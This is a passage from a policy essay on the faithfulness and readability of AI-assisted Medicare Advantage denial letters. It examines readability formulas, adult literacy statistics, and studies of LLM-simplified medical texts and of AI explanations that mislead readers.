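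Ziegler argues that Medicare Advantage decisions are often both inaccurate and opaque, and that CMS has focused too much on procedure and too little on enforcement. She wants insurers to disclose more data and write more specific denial letters, and patients to get more help with appeals. On this view, a specific reason matters because the patient has the strongest motive to notice a wrong decision.

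Medical necessity is a deliberately broad standard, which lets a reviewer consider everything about a patient. Ziegler cites research suggesting that more precise rules in private insurance have reduced access to care because they make no exceptions for unusual patients. A duty to give specific reasons could encourage insurers to adopt such rules, since a rigid rule is easy to cite. An explanation such as "We cover 14 days for a broken hip" could be specific and faithful even when the rule is bad for the patient. Insurers could avoid this by letting reviewers use their judgment and asking them to record which facts would have changed the decision.

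### When a clinician signs what a model proposed

The insurers' claim that people decide is hard to check, because a signature does not show how much the software influenced the person who signed. An insurer could measure that influence with a planted-cue test that randomly varies the recommendation on invented files. Suppose clinicians review 100 files marked "refuse" and 100 marked "approve", and they refuse 50 of the first set and 20 of the second. If the two sets of files are otherwise similar, the recommendation accounts for about 30 of the 50 refusals.

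The clinicians could give medical reasons for all 50 and believe them all. They might not know that the recommendation had swayed them, just as the shoppers denied that position had affected their choice of stockings. Even so, about 30 of their letters would leave out something that changed the outcome, and nobody could tell from the letters which 30.

State laws would treat these refusals differently. They would probably satisfy Colorado's rule on human approval, because a clinician reviewed and approved each one. They could be illegal in Texas, because software that recommends decisions seems to have partly made some of them. A Texas insurer would avoid this problem by giving its reviewers no recommendations, but relying only on their signatures might not be enough.

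Other records provide weaker evidence. A clinician who agrees with the software 98% of the time may be deferring to it, or the software may be very good. The review times that Arkansas would have collected could expose the worst cases, since nobody can read a 200-page file in 30 seconds. But a clinician could spend half an hour reading only the pages the software selected.

An insurer could learn more by hiding the software's recommendation until the clinician has read the file and entered a provisional decision. If the clinician changed "approve" to "refuse" after seeing the recommendation, the insurer could tell from the record that the denial letter needs to mention the software.

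## What a grade-eight reading level measures

A letter that gives the real reason for a refusal is little help to a patient who can't read it. Regulators and insurers often set a target reading level, such as grade eight (ages 13 to 14 in US schools), and check each letter with a readability formula. The usual formulas measure only the length of words and sentences, so a letter can meet the target whether or not it gives the real reason.

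### Scoring the day-16 letter

One of the most widely used formulas is the Flesch-Kincaid Grade Level:

grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

The day-16 letter reads, "You can walk 50 feet with a walker, so you no longer need daily skilled care." This sentence has 16 words and 20 syllables, counting "50" as "fifty". Sentence length contributes 0.39 × 16 = 6.24, and syllables per word contribute 11.8 × 1.25 = 14.75. Subtracting 15.59 from the total gives a grade of 5.4, well within a grade-eight target.

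SMOG, another common formula, counts only words of three or more syllables. *Medical Knowledge Simplification for Patients in the Era of LLMs* (2026), which scores LLM answers about diabetes with both formulas, gives it as:

grade = 3 + √(long words × 30 / sentences)

The letter has no words of three or more syllables, so its SMOG grade is 3, the lowest possible. Replacing "care" with "therapy" would raise the SMOG grade to 8.5 but the Flesch-Kincaid grade only to 6.9. SMOG is meant for longer texts. *SMOG Grading* (McLaughlin, 1969), which introduced the formula, used samples of 30 sentences and found smaller ones far less accurate.

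### What the grades are based on

Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues developed the Flesch-Kincaid formula for the US Navy in *Derivation of New Readability Formulas* (1975). They tested 531 enlisted personnel, mostly recent high school graduates, at four technical schools. A standard reading test gave each person a reading grade. Each person then read nine of 18 passages from Navy training manuals, with every fifth word missing, and tried to fill in the gaps. If half of the people who read at a certain grade filled in at least 35% of the gaps, the researchers assigned the passage that grade. They then looked for the combination of word and sentence length that best predicted the passages' grades.

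"Grade eight" therefore meant that half of the sailors who read at an eighth-grade level could restore about a third of the missing words, while the other half restored fewer. Kincaid and colleagues considered restoring a third of the words comparable to answering 75% of multiple-choice questions correctly.

The researchers wrote that readability formulas are accurate only to within one grade, but the new formula came that close to the sailors' results for only five of the 18 passages, and missed by more than two grades for nine. It rated a passage on when to salute at grade 9.3, when the sailors' results put it at 5.8, and a passage on rope at 11.8 instead of 16.1. The researchers had used these same passages to fit the formula, so its errors on new material could well be larger.

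McLaughlin fitted the SMOG formula to the publisher's grades for 390 passages from a set of school reading tests. Each passage's grade was the average reading grade of the children who answered every question about it correctly. SMOG predicts that grade to within 1.5 grades about 68% of the time. Because it is based on complete comprehension, it tends to give higher grades than formulas based on partial comprehension.

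Neither formula was fitted to readers like the patient in the day-16 example, who is 78 and recently left hospital, or to insurance letters.

### Edits that the score misses

The table shows how edits to the day-16 letter affect both scores. It also includes the faithful letter from the original example and a choppier version of it.

| Text | Flesch-Kincaid | SMOG |
|---|---|---|
| **Original:** "You can walk 50 feet with a walker, so you no longer need daily skilled care." | 5.4 | 3.0 |
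| **Invented fact:** "You can climb 20 stairs with a handrail, so you no longer need daily skilled care." | 5.4 | 3.0 |
| **Reversed fact:** "You cannot walk 50 feet with a walker, so you no longer need daily skilled care." | 6.1 | 3.0 |
| **Reversed word order:** "Care skilled daily need longer no you so walker a with feet 50 walk can you." | 5.4 | 3.0 |
| **Cut in two:** "You can walk 50 feet with a walker. You no longer need daily skilled care." | 2.3 | 3.0 |
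| **Faithful:** "Our software predicted that you would need 16 days, and you have had 16. It would have predicted 18 if you did not live with your daughter." | 5.4 | 8.5 |
| **Faithful, cut up:** "Our software predicted that you would need 16 days. You have had 16. You live with your daughter." | 2.5 | 6.2 |

The letter that mentions the stairs gets the same score as the original, even though the patient may never have tried them. Changing "can" to "cannot" makes the reason nonsensical and adds 0.7 of a grade, only because "cannot" has an extra syllable. With "can't", the grade would still be 5.4. Reversing the order of the words makes the letter unreadable but doesn't change either score.

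The faithful and unfaithful letters have the same Flesch-Kincaid grade, but the unfaithful one has a lower SMOG grade because the faithful one uses "predicted" twice. An insurer with a strict SMOG limit of 8.0 could send the unfaithful letter but would have to reject the one that gives the real reason. Replacing "predicted" with "guessed" would lower the faithful letter's SMOG grade to 3.

Splitting sentences in two lowers the Flesch-Kincaid grade more than any other edit in the table. Kincaid and colleagues pointed out in 1975 that this is an easy way to lower a score that depends on sentence length. But splitting also removes the words that connect a reason to a decision. In the original letter, "so" tells the patient that the walking is the reason for the decision. Without it, most patients would probably still infer this, but the insurer could later deny having said it.

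The faithful letter loses more. The choppy version mentions the daughter but leaves out that the patient would have got two more days without her, so the patient can't tell why the letter mentions the daughter. An LLM told to rewrite letters until they pass a grade target could easily make cuts like this in thousands of letters.

### Where the targets come from

The armed forces were setting reading-level limits half a century ago. Kincaid and colleagues mention a rule that required the narrative parts of the Air Force's C-5A technical manuals to score at or below a tenth-grade level on a similar formula. They advised the Navy to match its manuals to the reading ability of its personnel, which other researchers had measured at about grade nine or ten.

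Health care has adopted lower targets. *PlainPairs* (2026), which pairs drug-label texts for prescribers with those for patients, refers to a federal recommendation of grade six to eight for medication guides. *Readability of state-sponsored advance directive forms in the United States* examined forms for recording a patient's wishes about future care, and all of them exceeded the reading level that the National Work Group on Literacy and Health recommended for patient materials.

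Many of the reading-level targets for insurance come from Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes. The State of Oregon's *Readability scoring guide* requires grade six, which it defines as a Flesch-Kincaid score of 6.0 to 6.9, and cites a state rule and the federal Medicaid regulations. The federal rules on denial notices for employer plans and Medicare Advantage require understandable wording but do not specify a grade.

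### Whether the average adult reads at grade eight

People often defend these targets by saying that the average American reads at a seventh- or eighth-grade level. National University's *49 Adult Literacy Statistics and Facts for 2026* repeats this claim but also states that 54% of adults read below a sixth-grade level. The two claims are hard to reconcile, because if 54% of adults read below that level, so does the median adult.

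The main literacy survey, the Programme for the International Assessment of Adult Competencies (PIAAC), supports neither claim. It tests people on practical reading tasks and sorts them into proficiency levels. In the 2023 results, 28% of US adults were at Level 1 or below and 44% were at Level 3 or above, leaving 28% at Level 2 (*U.S. Adults Score on Par With International Average in Literacy Skills*, 2024, from NCES, the US government's education statistics agency). Education Week (2024) puts the average American at Level 2. In its examples, such a reader can follow a preschool's list of rules for parents but would struggle to look up who wrote a book in a library's online catalogue.

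None of these levels corresponds to a school grade. NCES explains in its *Frequently Asked Questions* about an earlier survey that it has no plans to convert results to grade levels because grade levels are "unsuitable for characterizing the skills of adults", who are often better at some kinds of reading than others. Grade levels are inconsistent even for children. Reinking (2026) notes in *How we should better comprehend grade level reading* that a pupil who tests at fourth grade in one state may test at third or fifth grade in another, because the states use different tests.

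The 54% figure seems to have come from an attempt to translate PIAAC levels into grades. KSDK's *Recent claims about American literacy statistics are misleading* traces it to *Reading the numbers* (Schmidt, 2022), an APM Research Lab article. The lab deleted the sentence containing the figure in November 2024, noting that PIAAC discourages such comparisons. *Are most Americans illiterate?* (Haspel and Greco, 2026) calls the sixth-grade claim a long-running misapplication of the survey. The claim still appears in research papers, including the July 2026 study of hospital policies described below.

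These surveys therefore can't show what share of adults could read a grade-eight letter. The 2023 results also describe working-age adults, so they are a poor guide to most people on Medicare. More than a quarter of those working-age adults are at the lowest levels, which is a good reason to write simply but not a reason to choose grade eight over grade seven or five.

### How often documents meet their targets

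In 2010 the paediatric researcher Susmita Pati and colleagues compared all 50 states' forms for renewing a child's Medicaid coverage. Medical Xpress' *Reading level of Medicaid renewal applications often too high* (2010) reports that 46 states had reading-level guidelines for Medicaid information, but about 21 of them (46%) failed to meet their own. Children were more likely to lose coverage in states with harder-to-read forms, and the risk rose with each grade level.

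That link may not be causal, since a state with a complicated form could also have complicated rules. *Caregivers' Health Literacy and Gaps in Children's Medicaid Enrollment* studied families in North Carolina, which had the highest reading-level goal of any state with a guideline (grade six to eight) and ranked 40th for actual readability. Even there, it found at most a weak association between caregivers' health literacy and gaps in their children's coverage, though gaps were more common among children whose caregivers had the least education.

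Hospitals' financial policies are a more recent example. Tax rules require nonprofit US hospitals to post a plain-language summary of the help they offer with bills. The summary should be "clear, concise, and easy to understand". *Readability of Hospital Patient Financial Policy Documents* (2026) examined policies collected from 336 randomly chosen hospitals between March and June 2025. The average Flesch-Kincaid grade was 11.2 for the full policies and 10.2 for the plain-language versions. Even the easiest version was above grade 9.4 at about 90% of hospitals.

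A difference of one grade suggests many hospitals shortened their policies without simplifying them much. Some of the remaining difficulty may come from a few unavoidable phrases. "Financial assistance policy" has nine syllables in three words, and a document about one has to repeat the phrase. Kincaid and colleagues expected repeated technical terms to push scores above the difficulty readers experience, because a reader has to learn a term only once.

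### Leaving the hardest words out of the count

Oregon's guide accounts for unavoidable terms by letting scorers leave out names of conditions and medicines, such as "hypertension" and "lisinopril", before they score a document in Microsoft Word. Scorers may also leave out proper names and titles, headers and footers, and any word that the document explains in simpler terms.

Suppose an insurer writes, "You no longer need daily skilled care for osteomyelitis because you have finished your vancomycin." The sentence has 15 words and 28 syllables, and it scores at grade 12.3. If "osteomyelitis" and "vancomycin" are left out of the scoring, 13 words and 17 syllables remain, and the score falls to 4.9. The sentence would then pass a grade-six limit, but a patient who doesn't know that osteomyelitis is a bone infection and vancomycin is an antibiotic would still have trouble understanding it.

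The exclusions are partly justified. Patients need a drug's exact name to look it up or discuss it with a doctor, and a score that counted every syllable would encourage writers to replace the name with "your medicine". Excluding words that the text explains, as in the guide's example "expedited (fast)", also encourages writers to explain them. But names of conditions and medicines are excluded whether or not the text explains them. A better rule would exclude a name like "osteomyelitis" only if the letter explains it, for example as "a bone infection".

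The guide treats titles the same way. One of its examples is "Denial of Medical Services Appeal and Hearing Request", which a patient who wants to challenge a refusal may need to understand more than anything else in the letter.

### How formulas compare with each other and with readers

The result also depends on which formula a regulator chooses. *PlainPairs* describes a review of medication guides in which 77% met a grade-eight target by Flesch-Kincaid, but only 11% did by the Gunning Fog index and 9% by the Fry graph. It also cites a 2013 comparison in which scores for the same health text differed by up to five grades, depending on the formula and on how the researchers had prepared the text. Preparation matters because a program may read a bulleted list without full stops as one long sentence. That is probably why Oregon's tips include adding punctuation to lists and headlines.

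*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) compared eight readability formulas with people's ratings of 60 plain-language summaries of scientific papers. Flesch-Kincaid had a correlation of only 0.16 with the ratings. The best formula, Dale-Chall, which counts unfamiliar words, reached 0.37. Ratings from five LLMs had higher correlations, from 0.45 to 0.56.

Readability formulas can overstate the difficulty of a text that defines its medical terms. One summary described a breath test for "acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a very serious lung disease". Readers rated the summary 4.05 out of 5 for ease, but most formulas put it at college level or above. The long name raised the grade level, and the formulas did not lower it for the definition that made the name understandable.

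With only 60 summaries, the true correlation for Flesch-Kincaid could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.4. The summaries were also all about science, and formulas should do better on texts that differ more widely. But *Readability Reconsidered* (2025) found the same pattern across five datasets. Measures based on language models tracked human judgments better than formulas did, with correlations of up to 0.73.

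Ratings show what people think of a text, which may differ from how hard they find it to read. *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues, 2025) measured reading effort more directly by recording the eye movements of 638 adults. Each person read newspaper paragraphs, some in the original wording and some simplified by language teachers. The researchers then checked whether paragraphs whose scores improved more with simplification also showed larger improvements in reading, such as less time spent on each word and fewer jumps back.

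Scores from old formulas, commercial systems used in schools, and LLMs such as GPT-5 all predicted these improvements poorly. The LLMs did poorly here even though their ratings matched readers' opinions better than formulas did in the study by Cachola and colleagues. A simpler measure, how unexpected each word is given the words before it, tended to do best. This comparison is close to an insurer's revision of a letter, because only the wording changes. A fall from grade nine to grade eight is therefore weak evidence that the new version is easier to read.

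### What a grade target is good for

Readability formulas are much better at separating texts of very different difficulty. McLaughlin had 64 university students read passages from eight periodicals and recall as much as they could. The more long words a passage had, the less the students recalled per minute of reading, and no passage was an exception.

A grade-eight limit would help with some denial letters. An invented example reads: "Continued authorization of skilled nursing facility services is denied because the submitted documentation does not substantiate a daily requirement for skilled intervention." Its Flesch-Kincaid grade is 20.3, far above the limit. "Your records do not show that you need daily skilled care" gives the same reason at grade 2.6. The limit would force the insurer to rewrite the first version without making any patient worse off.

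A grade-level target is also easy and inexpensive to enforce. Word calculates the score in seconds, and a regulator can check it by using the same software and the same exclusions. False reasons are not easy to catch, because auditing a stated reason requires access to the insurer's records and software.

A grade-level score is sensibly used as a screen for letters that are too hard to read. A letter that scores at grade 14 almost certainly needs rewriting, but someone still needs to read one that scores at grade six to check that it is clear.

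### Tools that look beyond word length

With some tools, a person judges what a formula leaves out. A rater using the Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool (PEMAT), from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, scores a document for understandability and actionability, which is whether readers can tell what to do next. The criteria include whether the purpose is obvious, whether the layout helps, and whether the text identifies at least one action the reader can take. The Clear Communication Index, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), is a similar checklist for public health materials, with items such as whether a document has one main message.

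The day-16 letter would do badly on actionability because it doesn't tell the patient how to appeal or what evidence to send. The faithful letter would too, but a writer could fix it by adding, "If your daughter cannot care for you during the day, tell us by Friday." That sentence would make little sense in the day-16 letter, which never mentions the daughter.

These tools take more time than a formula, and two raters may disagree. They also share a formula's main limitation, since a rater who sees only the letter can't tell whether walking affected the refusal. A letter that gives a false reason could get an excellent score if it has clear headings and a phone number for appeals.

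*Improving Written Communication to Promote Health Literacy* (2024), from the US nonprofit Center for Health Care Strategies (CHCS), recommends using formulas and checklists first, then testing the document with its intended readers. For a denial letter, that would mean asking patients why the insurer refused coverage and what they would do about it.

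## What readers understand and believe

Several teams have tested how well people understand medical texts that an LLM rewrote in plain language. Others have shown people an AI's diagnosis, sometimes a wrong one, and measured whether the reasons given for it persuaded them.

### Comprehension tests of simplified text

The largest test comes from Google and is reported in *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave 4,563 adults short texts from one of six subject areas, excluding anyone who had studied the subject. They randomly assigned each person to receive the original texts, versions simplified by Google's Gemini model, or both. Each text came with two multiple-choice questions, and only some participants could look back at the text while answering.

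Among people who could look back, simplification raised the share of correct answers from 44.3% to 48.2%.

| Subject | Gain in correct answers |
|---|---|
| Biomedical research papers | 14.6 points |
| Finance | 5.5 points |
| Aerospace and computer science | 3.8 points |
| Law | 3.5 points |
| **All six subjects** | **3.9 points** |

The overall gain was only 3.9 points, so the other two subjects, biology and English literature, must have averaged a loss of about 2 points. Yet readers of the simplified texts were more confident of their answers in both subjects. Guidroz and colleagues conclude that confidence is a poor proxy for comprehension.

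The legal texts, such as housing documents and contracts, are the most similar to a denial notice. Guidroz and colleagues describe the gain for these texts as significant, but only about 135 people read each version under each condition, so the true gain could easily be zero.

People who could not look back at the text scored up to 9 points lower, but simplification helped them by about the same amount. Even when they could see the simplified text, readers got about half the questions wrong. The participants were paid survey-takers with no stake in the material, and some probably rushed.

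Multiple-choice questions also let people recognise an answer they could not have given themselves. Holderried, Sonanini and colleagues (2026) used open questions instead in *Impact of GPT-4–Generated Discharge Letters on Patients' Medical Comprehension*. They asked 48 trained patient actors to read a hospital discharge letter and a plain version by GPT-4, in random order. The actors answered in their own words and could scroll back to the text. Doctors checked the answers for safety information, such as changed medicines and warning signs, without knowing which letter each answer came from.

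With the plain letter, the actors fully reported 45.7% of the items, up from 38.5%, and missed 24.3%, down from 34.8%. The gain was largest for medicines (50.8% to 66.9%) and very small for lifestyle advice (39.7% to 42.6%). Even with the plain letter, they missed 37% of the information about preventing complications. Many of the hardest items required linking one fact to another, such as a symptom of low blood sugar to what the patient should do about it. An appeal is similar, because the patient has to work out what evidence would answer the stated reason.

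**Readers understood GPT-4's letter better, although its readability score was slightly worse.** Bert, Rosset and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter*, tested a fictional Italian discharge letter and GPT-4's version of it on 341 adults recruited through social media. The median comprehension score was 2 out of 5 for the original and 4 for GPT-4's version. Among people with no health care background, the medians were 1 and 3.5. But GPT-4's version scored 48.6 on Gulpease, an Italian readability formula that gives easier texts higher scores, compared with 49.9 for the original.

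A second experiment, with 791 medical and nursing students, also found better comprehension and almost no change in Gulpease. *Evaluating ChatGPT for converting clinic letters into patient-friendly language* reports that readers of English clinic letters also understood the ChatGPT versions better, although only one readability index improved significantly.

Bert and colleagues assigned letters by whether a person's age was odd or even, which is not random but seems unlikely to matter much. A bigger weakness is that about a quarter of the adults in the first experiment left before finishing the comprehension questions. The new letter did not significantly help people find the date of the follow-up appointment in either experiment, and that date is a detail much like an appeal deadline.

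**Educated readers may gain less from simplification.** *Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports* (2026) randomly gave 803 people an original or simplified report of a brain scan. Average scores were 5.61 out of 7 for the original and 5.78 for the simplified version. The difference was significant in the paper's rank-based test, but the 0.17-point gap between the averages has a margin of error of about 0.19. More than 80% of these readers had a degree, so they may have had little to gain. Simplification did not change their anxiety.

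People's own ratings suggest much larger benefits. *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* (Alabed, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) pooled 38 studies and found that average understandability ratings rose from 2.16 to 4.04 out of 5 when reports were simplified. In *A Prospective Controlled Trial of Large Language Model-based Simplification* (2025), 200 cancer patients read either standard or simplified scan reports. Patients given simplified reports had a median reading time of two minutes, compared with seven for standard reports, and rated their comprehension much higher, but the main results did not include a test of what they had understood.

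Real patients may benefit more than survey-takers. *Large language models (LLMs) substantially improved patient comprehension of discharge summaries* (Xi, 2026) describes a study by Kumar and colleagues in which patients, especially those with limited health literacy, understood translated notes better, both by their own ratings and on an objective measure. *Layperson-Friendly AI Translation of Medical Documents to Improve Doctor–Patient Communication* (Hasani, Richter and colleagues, 2025) describes plans for two randomised trials with neurosurgery patients.

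### What rewriting loses and adds

Some of the simplified texts contained errors. Alabed and colleagues report an error rate of 7.2% across 13 studies, and a rate of 0.9% for clinically significant errors, which only two studies measured. In the trial with cancer patients, radiologists found factual errors in 6% of the simplified reports, omissions in 7% and inappropriate additions in 3%. They rated factual errors as severe in 4% of reports and omissions as severe in 4%, though some reports may have had both.

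Information that an LLM adds can be hard to notice because it often sounds helpful. AuntMinnie's *Large language models help patients understand radiology reports* describes a study in which 41 of 51 LLM summaries needed editing before patients could see them, usually to remove suggestions about prognosis, treatment or cause. *The quality and safety of using generative AI* tested the older GPT-3.5 on 100 discharge summaries. Of the rewritten instructions, 18% had potentially harmful problems and 3% included new medications.

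A comprehension test can miss omissions if the omitted items are not scored. GPT-4 left five of the 72 safety items out of the plain letters that Holderried and colleagues used, and they excluded those five from the scores for both the plain and the original letters. If readers of the original letters did as well on those five as on the other items, counting them would cut the plain letters' advantage from about 7 points to 4. The researchers report that the overall pattern held when they included all 72. *What's Going On With Me*, an earlier paper on GPT-4 patient letters, found 11 of 72 items missing.

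A test can also miss a distortion that its questions don't cover. The largest gain on any question in the Google experiment, 38 points, came from a passage about a lung disease. The original calls the disease "increasingly recognized", while the simplified version describes it as "becoming more common". Doctors may just have got better at spotting it. The question was about what happens to the lungs, so a reader could answer correctly and still wrongly believe that the disease is becoming more common.

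Rewriting can change how certain a statement is, too. If a scan report mentions "possible pneumonia" and the plain version reads "you have pneumonia", every word may be easy, but the patient now believes something the radiologist did not write. *Possible or Definite?* (2026) provides a measure of this that checks whether each finding is still there after rewriting, then whether its certainty stayed the same, increased, became a definite assertion or weakened.

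### Why a faithful letter needs testing again

Suppose an auditor has confirmed that the faithful day-16 letter, which cites the 16-day prediction and the daughter's effect on it, gives the basis of the refusal. The insurer then asks an LLM to simplify it and gets this:

"You have had all the days you need. Your daughter can help you at home."

The Flesch-Kincaid grade falls from 5.4 to about zero, but the letter is no longer faithful. It presents a prediction as a fact about what the patient needs. Like the choppy version, it also leaves out the two extra days for living without the daughter. The claim that she can help is new and unchecked, because the predictor used only the fact that she lives with the patient. The auditor's finding applies only to the old wording.

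An automatic check for lost information might score a serious omission the same as a minor one. The system that Guidroz and colleagues built splits a text into separate claims and looks for each one in the simplified version. It adds 2 points to the error score for a missing claim and 4 for a false one, whatever the claim is about. In a denial letter, the missing claim may be the only one that tells the patient what would have changed the decision.

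The second audit takes much less work than the first because the decision hasn't changed, so nobody needs to rerun the predictor. The auditor can compare the new wording with the saved results, then ask a few readers what the insurer would have done if the patient lived alone. People who read the first version should be able to answer, but probably not those who read the second. Hong and Roth found that a fluent rewrite removed most of an explanation's value for prediction, which suggests that such losses are common.

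### Explanations that persuade people of a wrong answer

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 people with no medical background whether the mole in each of 12 photographs was harmless or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. An image classifier suggested an answer for each photograph and was right on 10 of the 12. Each group saw the classifier's answer and confidence, either alone or with a heat map of the image, similar images, or an explanation written by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images. The table shows how people's accuracy with AI differed from their accuracy without it.

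| Shown with the answer | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points | +5.5 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points | +6.3 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | +7.7 points |

Written explanations helped the most when the classifier was right, adding 4.8 points compared with showing confidence alone, and did the most harm when it was wrong, subtracting 6.5. They did better overall because the classifier was usually right. If those effects stayed the same for a less accurate classifier, written explanations would be the better choice as long as it was right more than about 58% of the time. But that calculation treats a missed melanoma and a false alarm as equally bad, and the 6.5-point loss is only just statistically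 significant (p = 0.035).

Like the LLM that wrote the day-16 letter, GPT-4V had to give reasons for a decision that a separate system had made. When the classifier mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that "The shape of one half does not match the other half", which is a real warning sign of melanoma. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4V rarely invented signs but often cited ones that were unclear or only partly present.

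People were poor at judging these explanations. When the classifier was right, they followed its advice more often with a written explanation that dermatologists had rated as low quality than with a low-quality heat map. Lay raters in Afolabi and colleagues' experiment trusted three models about equally, although physicians rated one as clearly more accurate.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt may have made GPT-4V sound more confident. GPT-4V is also an old model, and newer ones could be more persuasive or more careful. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, and Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports the same main figures for the published version.

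### Whether explanations help doctors catch errors

In the same study, 153 primary care doctors did the harder task of naming the skin disease in a photograph. AI suggestions raised their accuracy by 21.5 points, and wrong suggestions barely lowered it. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu explains that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a lay person uses the explanation to form an opinion.

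That is plausible, but the doctors' results are weak evidence for it. Without AI they were right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could have fallen by only about 11 points even if they had accepted every wrong suggestion. The lay people started near 70%, so their accuracy could fall much further. A comparison with 320 medical students is more convincing, because the students did the same task as the doctors and relied on the AI more.

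Wrong AI suggestions can mislead even very experienced doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The experiment did not test written explanations.

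In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report a larger trial that compared different kinds of explanation. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked without AI. The others saw a diagnosis from GPT-4 with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 points higher than those without AI and 7.2 points higher than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

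Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors. Their own figures don't show this when compared with the brief output:

| Format | Followed a correct diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no explanation | 81.2% to 90.1% | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% to 94.0% | 30.4% |
| List of five diagnoses | 75.0% to 87.7% | 63.3% to 80.0% |

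The ranges depend on whether the explanation was correct. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with detailed reasoning as without it, but they accepted more correct diagnoses when they saw the reasoning. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases against 75%). The highest figure in the table, 94.0%, is for correct diagnoses with incorrect explanations, so errors in the reasoning did not make the radiologists less likely to accept a correct diagnosis.

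These percentages are based on few cases, since GPT-4 was wrong on only four of the 20 when it reasoned step by step. The benefit of step-by-step reasoning remained after adjustment for how often GPT-4 was right. It was not statistically significant when the comparison was limited to cases where all the formats were equally correct, but this restriction left out the cases where the researchers expected AI help to matter most.

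Other results are mixed. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis*, dermatologists were 2.8 points more accurate with AI explanations than with AI alone. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that physicians benefited much less from an LLM's answers when those answers were biased, and that adding a chain of thought did not restore the benefit. Explanations can make doctors somewhat more accurate on average, but there is little evidence so far that they help doctors reject a wrong answer.

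When doctors see the AI's suggestion may also matter. Xu and colleagues showed it to some doctors before they gave their own diagnosis and to others afterward. With written explanations, the share of doctors who were right only when the AI was right was 19 percentage points higher in the group that saw the suggestion first. Final accuracy was about the same in both groups, but the 19-point difference gives some support to hiding software's recommendation from an insurer's reviewers until they have entered a provisional decision.

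### What Medi-Cal readers noticed

Medi-Cal, California's Medicaid programme, covered about one in three Californians in 2022. Between 2020 and 2023, the California Health Care Foundation (CHCF) funded several projects in which researchers interviewed enrollees about Medi-Cal's forms, flyers and information sheets, revised the documents and tested them again. CHCF's *Making Medicaid Communications Easy to Understand* (2024) describes problems that no formula based on word and sentence length could find.

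One form included the questions, "Pregnant? Due date? Number of babies?" Their Flesch-Kincaid grade is 2.9, low enough to meet any regulator's limit. But readers found such personal questions intrusive and wanted to know why the state was asking, and CHCF warns that people who skip them could lose coverage. The suggested replacement addresses this objection by explaining that the answers affect family size and can help someone get or keep coverage. It scores about 8.5, so a state with a grade-six limit would have to reject it.

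One enrollee said she looked only at the bold text to find out why she had received a letter and what she had to do. She would miss a reason printed in ordinary type, but a readability formula gives every sentence the same weight. Another enrollee could not tell whether she would get coverage and complained that a document was "sending two different messages." Each sentence may have been simple on its own, but she found a contradiction when she read them together.

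CHCF also lists "medically necessary" among the phrases that confused people, and suggests explaining it as care needed to diagnose or treat an injury, illness or disease. UnitedHealth used the same phrase when it rejected Carol Clemens's appeal.

The interviews show what people found confusing and what they asked for, but they don't measure how much better readers understood the revised documents. They also covered forms and publicity, and a patient who has just lost coverage may read a letter quite differently.

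### Three questions for a denial notice

A good test of a denial notice would ask whether the reader can state the reason, judge whether it is true of them, and take a useful next step. Readers of the two day-16 letters might answer like this:

| Question | Original letter | Faithful letter |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the insurer stop paying? | "I can walk 50 feet." | "The software predicted 16 days. It would have been 18 if I lived alone." |
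| Is that true of you? | "Yes." | "I do live with my daughter, but she works all day." |
| What will you do next? | "Ask the therapist to test my walking again." | "Tell them nobody is home to help me." |

The unfaithful letter scores well if the tester compares the answers only with the letter, because the reader has understood it, the fact it gives is true, and a new walking test is a sensible response. The tester also has to compare the last answer with the audit, because only the reader of the faithful letter is disputing something that affected the decision.

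Testing the second question requires some letters that are wrong about the patient. The tester could give each reader an invented patient's history and tell half of the readers that the daughter has moved out, which would make the letter wrong. A reader in that half who still answers "yes" has understood the letter without checking it against the history. Real patients could later answer the same questions about their own letters.

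The experiments above also suggest how to design a good test. Readers should answer in their own words with the letter in front of them, as Holderried and colleagues' actors did. The readers should be about as old and as ill as the people who receive such letters. The tester should record confidence separately from correct answers, because simplification can raise one without the other. About 150 readers per letter would usually be enough to detect a rise from 60% to 75% in the share who choose a useful next step.

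None of the trials described here tested what people understand and believe when they read an AI-written denial notice. The closest evidence comes from readers of discharge letters, scan reports and legal texts, who had no denial to challenge.
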